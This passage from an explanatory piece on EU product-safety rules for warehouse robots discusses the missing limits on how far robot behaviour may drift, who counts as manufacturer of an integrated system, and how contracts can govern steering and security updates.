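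| Maker: record software versions and interventions | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 | IEEE 7001; ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | Old weights, training data and, arguably, routine steering updates |
| Maker: test robots in use and keep a register of complaints, where appropriate | Machinery Regulation, Article 10 | Spain's guide to monitoring plans; P3191 (draft, medical) | A rise in near misses that breaks no rule |
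| Maker: manage quality, monitor and report incidents, for high-risk AI only | Requirements due by August 2028 | EN 18286 | The wording of the requirements; probably the steering and grasping |
| Integrator: assess the combined system | Machinery Regulation | P2817 (draft) | Updates to the robot that the integrator never hears about |
| Employer: keep equipment safe on site | Directive 2009/104/EC | No IEEE document aimed at employers | Telling the maker that the shelves have moved |
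| Maker: disclose evidence and pay for injuries caused by defects | Product Liability Directive | IEEE 7001 | Data deleted before the claim |

### The missing threshold

None of these documents states how much a robot's behaviour may change. The Machinery Regulation refers to hazardous situations and foreseen changes, and EN 18286 is too general to contain figures for robots. Two makers could therefore follow the same quality procedure with very different results. One might let the average passing distance change by 5 cm and the other by 20 cm. If the average then falls from 80 cm to 66 cm for both makers' robots, the first maker investigates and the second does not, although its robots have lost almost half of their 30 cm margin above the 50 cm minimum.

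Agreeing on a number would not be enough, because the same change can look small on one measure and large on another. Suppose passing distances at blind corners are normally distributed with an average of 80 cm, and two passes in a thousand are closer than 60 cm, which implies a standard deviation of about 7 cm. If the average falls to 75 cm and the spread stays the same, about 15 passes in a thousand are closer than 60 cm. The average has only just reached a five-centimetre tolerance, but the number of near misses has risen almost eightfold.

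A useful standard would therefore set limits on near misses as well as on averages. Because a heavy machine in a narrow aisle needs tighter limits than a light one in an open hall, the standard could require each maker to derive its own limits from the harm a closer pass could cause, and to publish them before sale. Customers could then compare robots, and inspectors would have specific limits to enforce.

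### Maker, integrator and employer

An integrator is a firm that installs robots and connects them to the rest of a site. Under the Machinery Regulation, a group of machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole counts as machinery in its own right. An integrator that links ten warehouse robots to a conveyor and a traffic-control system, and sells the result under its own name, is therefore likely to be the manufacturer of the combined system. A warehouse firm that builds such a system for its own use can also be its manufacturer.

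This complicates the rule on substantial modification. Suppose the integrator assessed the system with version 41 of the steering, and the robot's maker then sends version 42. The maker planned that update, so it is not a substantial modification of the robot. But the integrator is the manufacturer of the combined system, and it may know nothing about the update. If the new steering brings robots to the conveyor so fast that the system needs an extra guard wired into the safety controls, the update could be a substantial modification of the system. The robot's maker would then have carried out that modification, though it may never have seen the conveyor.

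The employer may also fail to keep the maker and the integrator informed. For a robot without high-risk AI, no product law clearly requires the employer to tell the maker what has changed on site. A contract can fill much of this gap. It could require the maker to notify the integrator of each update and provide test results for that type of site. It could also require the employer to report new layouts, and give the employer the right to postpone an update until somebody has checked it.

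Postponing an update that changes the steering may also delay the repair of a security flaw. To avoid this, the maker would have to release the repair and the steering change separately, so that a site can accept the repair immediately and keep the old steering until the integrator has looked at the conveyor.
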